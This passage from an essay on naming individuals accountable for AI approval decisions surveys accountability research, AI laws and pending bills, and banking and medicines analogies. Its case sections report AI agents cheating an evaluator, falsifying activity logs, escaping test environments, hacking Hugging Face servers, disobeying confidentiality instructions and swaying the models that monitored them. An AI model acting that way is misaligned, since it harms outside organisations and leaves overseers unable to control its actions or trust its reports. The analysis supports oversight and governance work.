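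Whether people are judged on their method or their results also affects how they decide. In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) ran two laboratory experiments in which participants estimated probabilities. Some expected to justify how they had reached their estimates, others expected to be assessed only on how good the estimates proved to be, and a comparison group expected neither. Having to justify the method improved calibration, the match between how likely people say events are and how often those events occur. Accountability for results did not improve calibration comparably and tended to make the estimates noisier.

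Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, found a similar pattern when they studied people who keep investing in failing projects. Students allocated company money to a product that then did poorly. Those who expected to answer for how they made the decision put less additional money into it than those who expected to answer for the results. An approver faces a similar temptation to continue an expensive training run that has begun to produce worrying behaviour, with far more at stake.

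*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), found that accountability often fails to improve judgement and sometimes makes it worse. Accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience with a legitimate reason to ask. The audience should also care about accuracy and method, and people should not know its views. People who learn they are accountable only after committing themselves tend to put their effort into defending their choice.

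These findings support writing the record before the decision. They also show a weakness in any record that only colleagues read, because an approver at an AI developer usually knows what her chief executive wants to hear and is less likely to know what an outside supervisor thinks.

A later, much larger experiment had partly opposite results. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability during a ten-month forecasting tournament. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which helped other people's forecasts. Forecasters who answered for both had some of each advantage.

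Feedback probably explains the difference. Tournament forecasters get a steady flow of questions with clear answers, so they can learn from their mistakes. An approver makes few large decisions, and a year without incident after a release may mean only that nobody found the flaw. It therefore makes sense to judge her mainly on the decision rather than its outcome. But if she relied on a checkable forecast, such as how often a safeguard would fail, reviewers would lose useful information by ignoring whether the forecast was accurate.

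Reviewing the method has its own risk, since an approver may get better at answering warnings on paper than at acting on them. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly acknowledge that people with too much personal exposure choose whichever decision is easiest to defend.

### How a record fails

A company can write the record of an approval after the decision, so the file contains genuine dissent that the approver never had to weigh before deciding. A timestamp that the company can't alter would expose this. AI agents can also falsify records, as the agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 did with their own activity logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the system that monitors an agent to log what the agent did.

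A record that covers only the final release can miss the most important decisions. Marsh's record includes the fact that testing lasted a week, but not who cut it from three weeks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the model that did most of the damage as an internal research model that the company never intended to release, so a release record would have had no entry for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Somebody chose or accepted those training tasks, and a release-only scheme would not have required that person to sign anything.

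Even a complete and timely record may change nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on institutional theory, in which organisations may adopt a procedure because it looks respectable but carry on their daily work as before. They want the explanation to be able to lead to a repair, a change in the organisation or, where warranted, a penalty. An outsider could test a company's record-keeping by asking for one case in which an objection changed a decision.

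It is especially cruel to hold someone accountable for a decision they had no real power over. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame and so protect the system, even though the operator had little control over it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand at an altitude where they had little practice. The pilots made serious errors, but the automation that had left them so little practice got less of the blame.

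At an AI developer, the person blamed for a failure she had little control over could be an engineer on call at night. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms protects an engineer who pauses an activity, because she has done what the company asked. If she clears an alarm that turns out to be real, her name will be on the decision. Investigators should then ask whether half an hour was enough time and whether anyone had told her about earlier alarms.

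### What an objector can rely on

Rosenbacke and colleagues want objectors to have the same protection as Toyota's assembly workers, any of whom may pull a cord to stop the line without being punished. Developers' written promises offer narrower protection. Statutes protect some whistleblowers, but in an ordinary disagreement over whether a model is ready, an employee depends mostly on what her company has promised.

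In its Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, Anthropic promised to let staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and to protect them from retaliation. It also promised a route to the board for reports about the officer's own conduct, and said it would not use non-disparagement clauses in ways that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

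These promises help most when someone has broken a rule. An employee who thinks a release is unwise but allowed by the policy has no breach to report. The officer also helped approve releases under that policy, so a complaint about a release would often be about the officer's own decision. It might reach the board only if someone classed it as a complaint about the officer's conduct.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is somewhat broader. Any employee can use a separate Raising Concerns Policy to report breaches of the framework or raise concerns about how the company applies it. OpenAI commits to investigating reported breaches and correcting those it confirms.

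After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced another route for reports of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended). OpenAI's technical report describes a protocol for passing these reports to the right team, whether they come from an employee or an automated monitor. The company also planned to clarify who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it. These measures should help an employee who notices something strange, but they offer less help to one who disagrees with a senior colleague about what it means.

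In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." The researchers dispute this and say they don't believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors, describes the dispute and takes the researchers' side. Its writers help AI whistleblowers speak out.

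Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside groups investigating the Hugging Face incident. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of a company IT error, and had reported it within minutes. Balesni had worked with executives and the board on an agreement between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning understandable to people. He said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI repeated its accusation but, according to Koch and the co-authors, gave no further evidence.

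An outsider can't tell from the public record who is right. Companies have secrets that staff may not share, and an employer may be unable to publish its evidence against someone it has dismissed. As described, the dispute is about how the three handled information, not about anyone's refusal to approve a model. It still matters for objections, because outside evaluators depend on employees who can speak to them without guessing what they are allowed to share. If OpenAI had specified in writing what each contact person could share and with whom, that document would now be evidence for one side or the other.

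David Robinson, the former lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports, called the company's culture "broken" in an article for *The Atlantic*, reported by Engadget. He said the company was moving from one launch to the next without the care he thought necessary. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where layers of checks and slow planning keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. In such a culture, a tester who asks for two more weeks may not be punished, but her request comes too late to matter because the next launch is already approaching.

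Objections do seem to work sometimes at OpenAI. Researchers' concerns contributed to its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, as the previous section described. But employees had told Frenkel and colleagues that the company ignored their warnings about security. Both accounts may be accurate. An objection to a particular model, backed by test results, gives an approver something definite to act on, whereas acting on a general warning about security means spending money and time guarding against an attack that hasn't happened.

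### The human decisions behind the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's detailed public timeline of the Hugging Face incident shows what a decision record might have added. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, covers events from May to July 2026. Agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations exchanged messages across runs that should have stayed separate. They also cheated an evaluator and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps, but people decided several times whether to continue the work.

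Some of the choices came before the first signs of trouble. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models were running with reduced safeguards, which it does deliberately in such tests to measure a model's full hacking ability. That is a reasonable aim, but it means that preventing harm depends more on the containment around the test.

The table follows the human decisions in OpenAI's technical report, from the first sighting until the company connected its own agents to the breach.

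| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did | Whom OpenAI identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued | "An internal team" saw the activity; no decision-maker |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using an improvised message board | Staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop | On-call response staff |
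| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator-level control of a shared internal service | They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials | Incident responders |
| 5–6 July | The leaders in charge of detection and response did not grasp that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered | They put a rebuilt service online with new restrictions | Incident responders |
| 7 July | The same | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed | Nobody |
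| 19–20 July | A new alert, then evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the breach that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July | They stopped the evaluation and informed Hugging Face | Responders |

None of these decisions has a published owner in Rosenbacke and colleagues' sense, a person whom others can ask about the decision afterwards. OpenAI identifies at most a team or a role. It is unclear whom the on-call staff were advising on 27 June. Either they had stop authority and chose not to use it, or someone the account doesn't identify accepted their advice.

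The most important gap concerns 7 July, when OpenAI let the tests resume. It already knew that agents in an evaluation had taken over one of its services, and letting the tests resume was an approval by any definition. Agents reached the internet again the next day. By 13 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and the company's own timeline, they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports that executives received regular updates during the later response and that its safety governance bodies reviewed the remedies, but it does not say that either group took part in the decision to resume.

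The company already had the information it needed for a better decision. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but a week later the leaders in charge were still unaware of it. Rosenbacke and colleagues measure a delay of about two months, from May, when engineers first saw unauthorised activity, to the July audit that revealed its significance. They want developers to record such intervals.

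If OpenAI had required a decision record before the tests resumed, someone would have had to list what was known about the takeover and find a colleague to argue against restarting. The team that had seen the activity in May, or the responders from June, would have been obvious choices. If one of them had mentioned the message board, an approver might have delayed the tests until somebody had read it. But this depends on whoever compiled the record knowing whom to ask. A hurried manager could have filled in all five stages honestly and still left out the message board.

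OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is the company's estimate of its own system, and a warning doesn't guarantee that staff will stop a test. In June, someone received an alert and let the test continue.

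If individuals were blamed, it would most likely be the on-call staff of 27 June, because they made the only recorded judgement that the test did not need to stop. That would be a clear case of Elish's crumple zone. OpenAI later planned to clarify who may pause an activity, which suggests that this was unclear to the staff at the time. Whoever was responsible for the incident response plan has at least as much to explain.

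Outside investigators have not filled the gaps. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and covered 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their assignment covered only 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes the sighting in May. The investigators were also studying how the agents behaved, so even a longer period might not have revealed who approved what.

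The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. It also reports that the investigators used AI models to help analyse the agents' activity, and that Wijk said the agents' reasoning often swayed these models. A page written by a human approver on 7 July would have been far easier to check.

The UN panel relied on the companies' disclosures, the METR investigation and wider research, so it could hardly identify decision-makers whom those sources omit. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were not followed, but does not attribute this to anyone. The panel worries more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. If so, naming an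 approver would help only when that person could trust the monitoring results.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* gives more detail about what appears to be the internal model that OpenAI withdrew and later restored. The model had ignored instructions to keep its test results private and posted them publicly, and OpenAI improved the safeguards before bringing it back. OpenAI withdrew the model voluntarily, and one employee praised the company for accepting slower research as a result. But OpenAI apparently did not disclose the posting for at least ten weeks. Outsiders could have learned sooner from a published summary that the model was back and who had approved its return.

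### When an outside contractor shares control

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a third party's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' live systems. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing before release.

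Shared control makes it harder to identify the person responsible. Anthropic decides which model to test and whether to use a contractor, but the contractor may know much more about the test environment's outside connections. Each could reasonably assume that the other had checked them. The record would need to name one person at the contractor who confirmed that the environment was closed and one at Anthropic who had grounds to accept that assurance. An Anthropic employee named alone might have to answer for settings she had never been able to see, while a record naming only the contractor would omit whoever chose the contractor and decided how closely to supervise the work.

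These incidents also came to light differently from the OpenAI case. OpenAI staff saw signs while the activity was under way and let it continue, so a record could have captured their decisions not to stop it. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old transcripts after another company raised the alarm. If nobody was reading the transcripts at the time, nobody had a warning to accept or override. In that case, the decisions to examine are the approval of the test arrangements and whatever choice left the transcripts unread. A contract could settle both in advance by stating who reads the logs during a test, how soon, and which of the two companies can shut the test down.

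## Legal duties and penalties that fall on individuals

Most of the law on frontier AI applies to the developer as a company and lets it decide which of its staff are responsible for what. British banking law and European medicines law assign duties to particular people, who can lose money or their careers for breaching them. In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed prison terms for AI executives, but for a narrower range of decisions than they implied in some of their speeches.

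### AI law in force

| Instrument | Named role | Who pays a penalty | Protection for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | No named approver | The developer, up to $1 million per violation | Yes, for employees who work on serious safety risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No named approver | The developer, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | None in the act itself |
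| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 | No named approver | The developer, on the same scale as in New York | Yes, modelled on California's |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, from August 2025 | Four kinds of responsibility, which the company assigns to posts or bodies | The developer, under the EU's AI Act | A promise not to retaliate, alongside EU whistleblower law |
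| White House Accord, signed September 2026 | A board committee | Nobody | None that a court could enforce |

California's *SB 53* requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework. A developer can face a civil penalty for failing to comply with its own framework, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. If the framework says the head of safety must approve every large training run, the company breaks the law when someone else approves one. A framework that says only that an "appropriate" body will decide is much harder to violate. The law therefore gives a company's lawyers a reason to leave the approver's title out of the document.

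SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) still credits the law with providing a secure channel for concerns and making employers post notices of these rights. As the bill went through the legislature, lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

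Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The tester who asked Helen Marsh for two more weeks at the imaginary company was worried about long tasks. The law would probably not protect her unless she had grounds to expect harm on that scale or believed that the company was breaking the law. It also doesn't clearly cover conversations with outside safety organisations. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October said the company no longer trusted him because of such conversations.

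New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions (DLA Piper, 2026), so employees there must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by Morrison Foerster, reports that the final amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level. The amendment also gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That department already requires banks' chief executives and heads of information security to sign a yearly statement about compliance with its cybersecurity rules, a precedent the new office could follow if it wanted to require personal signatures.

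Illinois copied California's whistleblower protections and added an annual independent audit, which neither of the other states requires. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. The safety framework and audit requirements start in January 2028, a year after the disclosure and whistleblower rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor who checks whether a company followed its framework should at least be able to ask who approved each decision.

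The EU code goes furthest in assigning roles. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed. Signatories commit to dividing responsibility for systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The managers who run the risky work are responsible for its risks, and another executive monitors how well they manage them. A board committee or similar body oversees both, and auditors check how the risks are managed.

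Under the code, the monitoring executive should not also run research or product development. OpenAI would therefore have to give that role to someone other than Mia Glaese while she led both research and safety. A company that breaks the AI Act's rules for these models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act sets no such fine for an executive who neglects the monitoring.

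President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September. Its commitments include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound, Krishnan reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026).

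### Prison terms in the pending bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully violates such an order, or wilfully directs someone else to, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The act would also set a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, which could apply to people outside the company who knowingly help it defy the order.

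If the Secretary orders the imaginary company to suspend a training run and the approver tells her team to let it finish overnight, she has probably committed a crime. Approving the same run the day before the order arrived would not have been a crime under this bill, however weak her evidence. The criminal penalty is there to enforce the government's authority to stop a run. Other parts of the bill cover the quality of the original approval, and their penalties fall on developers.

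One of those parts comes close to requiring a named approver. Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year, who would assess whether they had designated senior staff to implement their safety framework and given those staff enough authority. Developers would also give the government the names of three contact people, but the main contact's stated duty is to receive inquiries.

The bill could leave employees worse off. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. It is unclear whether California's employee protections would survive. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, criticizes it for dropping the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft. Under the bill,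 an employee could report an incident confidentially to the Commerce Department, but it would not stop her employer from firing her for doing so.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would extend the main federal law against hacking. MeriTalk reports that it would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. The "reason to know" standard would make it hard for an approver to claim ignorance if a test report showed that the model could break into servers. Skipping the test might not help if other evidence suggested that the model could do so.

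Murphy described the bill as threatening "the heads of big AI companies" with prison. Reports, including *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), describe liability for developers and operators, which will usually be companies, so prosecutors would still have to connect a particular executive to the offence. An executive who read the test report and approved the release anyway would be easier to charge than one whose staff never showed it to her, which gives executives an unhealthy reason not to ask for test reports.

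The harshest penalties are in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Executives who violated the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Companies could lose their federal charters and have to surrender their technology to be destroyed. Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*, quotes Sanders's office comparing the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

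Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines a banned system partly as one that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A person who approves a training run has no test results for the finished model, so she has to predict what it will be able to do. If her prediction is wrong, she could face 20 years in prison, unless prosecutors had to prove that she intended to build a banned system or knew she probably would.

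None of these bills looked close to becoming law in autumn 2026. LegiScan listed the *FRONTIER Act* as pending in a House committee, and Scripps News considered the Sanders bill unlikely to pass. Bills that Congress has not passed when the current session ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

### Senior managers in British banking

Britain made individual bankers more accountable after finding that it could penalise almost no one for the 2008 financial crisis. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that senior bankers had avoided responsibility by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers regime, which started for banks in March 2016 and later spread to most financial firms.

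A bank cannot put someone in one of its most senior posts until a regulator has approved them. It must also send the regulator a statement of responsibilities, a short document setting out what the person is in charge of. A separate map shows how all the senior managers' responsibilities fit together, so gaps and overlaps are visible before anything goes wrong.

To act against a senior manager, the regulator must prove that the bank broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where it happened, and that she did not take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop it. Parliament had first planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped that idea before the regime began.

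What counts as reasonable depends on the job. Official guidance focuses on what the manager knew or should have known, how carefully she delegated and supervised, whether she acted on warnings, and how she handled the handover when she started. Regulators are supposed to judge her by what was known at the time. A manager can therefore be in charge when a disaster happens without having breached her duty, but she must still supervise the tasks she delegates.

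Senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail commit a separate criminal offence and can be imprisoned for up to seven years. Prosecutors do not seem to have used this offence.

Carlos Abarca was the chief information officer of TSB, a British bank then owned by the Spanish bank Sabadell. TSB rented its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds, and wanted to move its customers to a new platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, built the platform and was to run it with many subcontractors. TSB had planned to switch in November 2017 but postponed when the work fell behind.

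The switch took place over a weekend in April 2018. The customer data moved across successfully, but the platform failed almost immediately. Many of TSB's 5.2 million customers could not get into their accounts or make payments properly, and the bank did not return to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in compensation, and in 2022 regulators fined it £48.65 million.

In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he agreed to settle. The regulator found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its outsourcing properly. After the postponement, he should have had the bank formally reassess whether SABIS could do the job. Shortly before the switch, he relied on SABIS's written assurances that it was ready, which included expectations about work not yet done. He did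 not do enough to find out what the assurances were based on or whether the subcontractors were ready.

The regulator had to show what Abarca was responsible for, which rule the bank had broken in that area and what he failed to do about it. It did not have to show that he caused the outage or that better checks would have prevented it. An Anthropic employee who accepted a contractor's word that a test environment had no route to the internet would be in a similar position, because a British-style regulator would ask what she did to check.

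Abarca had to supervise a supplier that belonged to his own bank's owner, which probably made it harder to demand more proof. A review that TSB commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May also criticised the board for not questioning the timetable hard enough. The regulators announced no fine for the chief executive or the directors. Abarca had a clear statement of responsibilities and had committed a specific lapse. More people shared responsibility for the pressure to switch in April, so it was harder to build a case against any one of them.

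In the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. These firms were answering their own supervisor, and the evaluation had no comparison group of banks without the regime. Their answers are decent evidence that managers had noticed their new duties, but only weakly support the claim that banks had become safer.

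Penalties have been rare. In the regime's first four or five years, the Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, opened roughly three dozen investigations into senior managers. The only fine from that period was the £642,430 that Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, paid in 2018 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous whistleblowing letter. The small number of penalties could mean that managers behave carefully because they know who will be held responsible, or that cases are too hard to prove, but the fines alone don't show which.

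In July 2025 the government and the two regulators proposed reforms meant to halve the regime's administrative burden. The regulators planned rule changes for 2026 that would give firms more time to fill a vacant post and let them update statements of responsibilities less often. The Treasury wanted new legislation to reduce the number of posts that need approval in advance and to replace the statutory checks on less senior staff. The proposals left the reasonable-steps test in place. Nearly a decade after the regime began, complaints were mostly about forms and waiting times, which a scheme for only a handful of AI developers could avoid.

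### A named person for every batch of medicine

Under European medicines law, an individual called a Qualified Person must certify in a register that each batch of a medicine meets the law's requirements and the terms of the medicine's authorisation before the batch can go on sale. Inspectors can read the register for at least five years afterwards. Every authorised manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, who normally has a degree in pharmacy, chemistry or a related science and at least two years' practical experience in making and testing medicines.

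A Qualified Person can rely on laboratory staff, the factory's quality system and confirmations from Qualified Persons at other sites instead of carrying out every test herself, provided that she has grounds to trust them. If a temperature sensor failed during production, for example, staff have to investigate whether it affected the batch, and she has to be satisfied with their answer. The company cannot release the batch without her certificate, even if its sales department wants to. National authorities can discipline a Qualified Person who neglects her duties and may suspend her while they investigate.

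A Qualified Person has the authority to stop a batch of medicine from being released, and must hold a professional qualification to do the job. A regulator has already used clinical trials to decide that the medicine is worth its risks, so the Qualified Person only has to check that the batch matches what the regulator approved. An AI approver has to make both judgements at once, often for a product with no agreed specification.

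The checking half of the job would transfer more easily to AI. A certifier at a developer could confirm that the model being released is the version the evaluation team tested, that the tests in the framework are complete and that the safeguards are switched on, without knowing what level of risk society should accept. No study appears to isolate the effect of having a Qualified Person. American drug factories give similar powers to a quality unit rather than to one named individual, but the two systems differ in too many other ways for a simple comparison.

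### Officers under American law

An American executive can be held criminally liable for failing to prevent a crime by their company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Food inspectors found rodents in a company warehouse in Philadelphia in 1970 and in another in Baltimore in 1971. They wrote to Park about Baltimore, and he asked his staff to deal with it. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, conditions had improved, but there were still signs of rodents. The company pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, and a jury convicted him on five counts. The judge fined him $50 for each.

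In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions. The government had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. It did not have to show that he intended any harm or took part in the violation. An officer can defend herself by showing that she was powerless to prevent the problem. Park had delegated the work to people he trusted, but the trouble in Philadelphia had already given him reason to doubt that this was working.

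Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine. It can lead to prison even though the offence is minor. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company linked to a large salmonella outbreak in 2010.

The Park doctrine works only where a statute creates an offence that requires no guilty intent, as food and drug law does. None of the state AI laws creates such an offence, and the FRONTIER Act's criminal penalty applies only to wilful conduct. If Congress adopted the doctrine for AI, someone who approved a harmful release could be guilty even if she had ignored no warning, as long as the company had broken the law and she had the power to stop the violation. This would suit clear rules, such as a ban on testing hacking agents on machines connected to the internet, but it would be harsh for a rule as open-ended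 as "keep risk to an acceptable level".

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, officers owe a different kind of duty, to the company rather than to the public. The state's courts had long held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems and must not knowingly ignore signs of trouble. In January 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery confirmed that officers have this oversight duty too. Shareholders in that case had accused David Fairhurst, the global head of human resources at McDonald's, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself.

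An officer's duty usually covers her own area, so the head of security would have to pass serious warnings about security up to the chief executive or the board. She may also have to report a glaring problem elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so their officers already owe this duty. An executive who knew in early July 2026 that agents had taken over an internal service, and deliberately kept that from her superiors, might have breached her duty.

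Shareholders rarely win such cases, because they have to show bad faith, and carelessness is not enough. In the Hugging Face incident, the leaders in charge seem not to have understood what the agents were doing. Shareholders also sue on the company's behalf, so the board normally decides whether a suit goes ahead. The McDonald's case ended within weeks for that reason. The court dismissed the claims against the directors in March 2023, and without those claims the shareholders could not pursue Fairhurst either.

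### Who ends up paying

A penalty has less effect on an executive if somebody else pays it. Delaware lets a company cover an officer's legal costs, settlements and even fines if she acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reasonable cause to think she was breaking the law. This weakens the Park doctrine for offences that need no guilty intent, where it is strictest. An officer convicted of such an offence may well have acted in good faith, so her employer may be able to pay her fine, but she would have to serve any prison sentence herself.

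When shareholders bring an oversight claim on the company's behalf, the company generally can't pay the officer's damages, because the money would come straight back to it. It can buy the officer insurance that covers them. Most of these cases settle before a court finds bad faith, which makes the insurer more likely to cover the settlement.

In *Outside Director Liability*, Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) searched for cases in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs from their own pockets, and found 13 in 25 years. Outside directors are part-time and further from daily decisions than an approver would be, so the number for executives may well be higher. The finding still suggests that someone can spend years dealing with a lawsuit and worrying about it, yet end up paying almost nothing.

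British financial regulators bar firms from paying an employee's regulatory fine or insuring her against one, although insurance can cover her legal costs. Abarca was therefore supposed to pay his £81,620 fine himself. An American AI law with personal fines would need a similar ban, or developers would probably treat the fines as another cost of employing senior people.

### Does personal liability backfire?

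The most worrying objection is that people who fear punishment will hide problems. Joe Sullivan was Uber's head of security when hackers stole data on 57 million users and drivers in 2016. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign nondisclosure agreements while federal regulators were investigating an earlier breach. A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing that investigation and concealing a crime, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation.

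The case partly supports the objection, because an experienced security chief hid a breach that his company had a duty to disclose. But his crime was the cover-up, and telling the truth becomes the safer choice if the law punishes concealment heavily and honest mistakes lightly or not at all. The 2026 bills don't clearly do this. The FRONTIER Act would forbid knowingly misleading statements in a developer's report on a new model, but the penalty for them would fall on the developer. The Act's penalty for individuals is for defying an order.

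Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied bankers in nineteenth-century New England who were personally liable for some of their banks' debts. Creditors' access to a wife's property depended on whether the couple had married before or after a change in the law. Banks took more risk when more of the banker's household wealth was protected from creditors. Wedding dates otherwise had little to do with how a bank was run, so this is fairly strong evidence that personal liability itself makes people more careful.

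Personal liability can make people more careful, but it can also reduce useful work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts, with up to 20 years in prison for a wilfully false certificate. In *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking*, Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter (2010) found that after the act, American public companies cut research and investment and held more cash relative to British and Canadian ones. The act also changed much else, including the rules for boards and auditors, so personal liability may explain only part of this.

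Supporters of liability want some extra caution about the most dangerous training runs. Caution does more harm when delay is itself risky, as when an approver holds back a tool that would help hospitals find security flaws before criminals do. British regulators can in principle penalise a manager for failing to act as well as for acting, and an AI regime could do the same. Penalties for inaction would be hard to enforce, because the harm from withholding a tool is difficult to see.

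Naming the people responsible may improve their work even if their legal risk barely changes. Britain began requiring the partner in charge of a company audit to sign the report in her own name. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found signs of better audits afterwards, along with higher fees. When American regulators required firms to disclose the partner's name, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, found no consistent improvement. American partners are named on a separate form, which may matter less to them than signing the report. This evidence is too mixed to show that naming people would, by itself, do much to improve decisions at AI developers.

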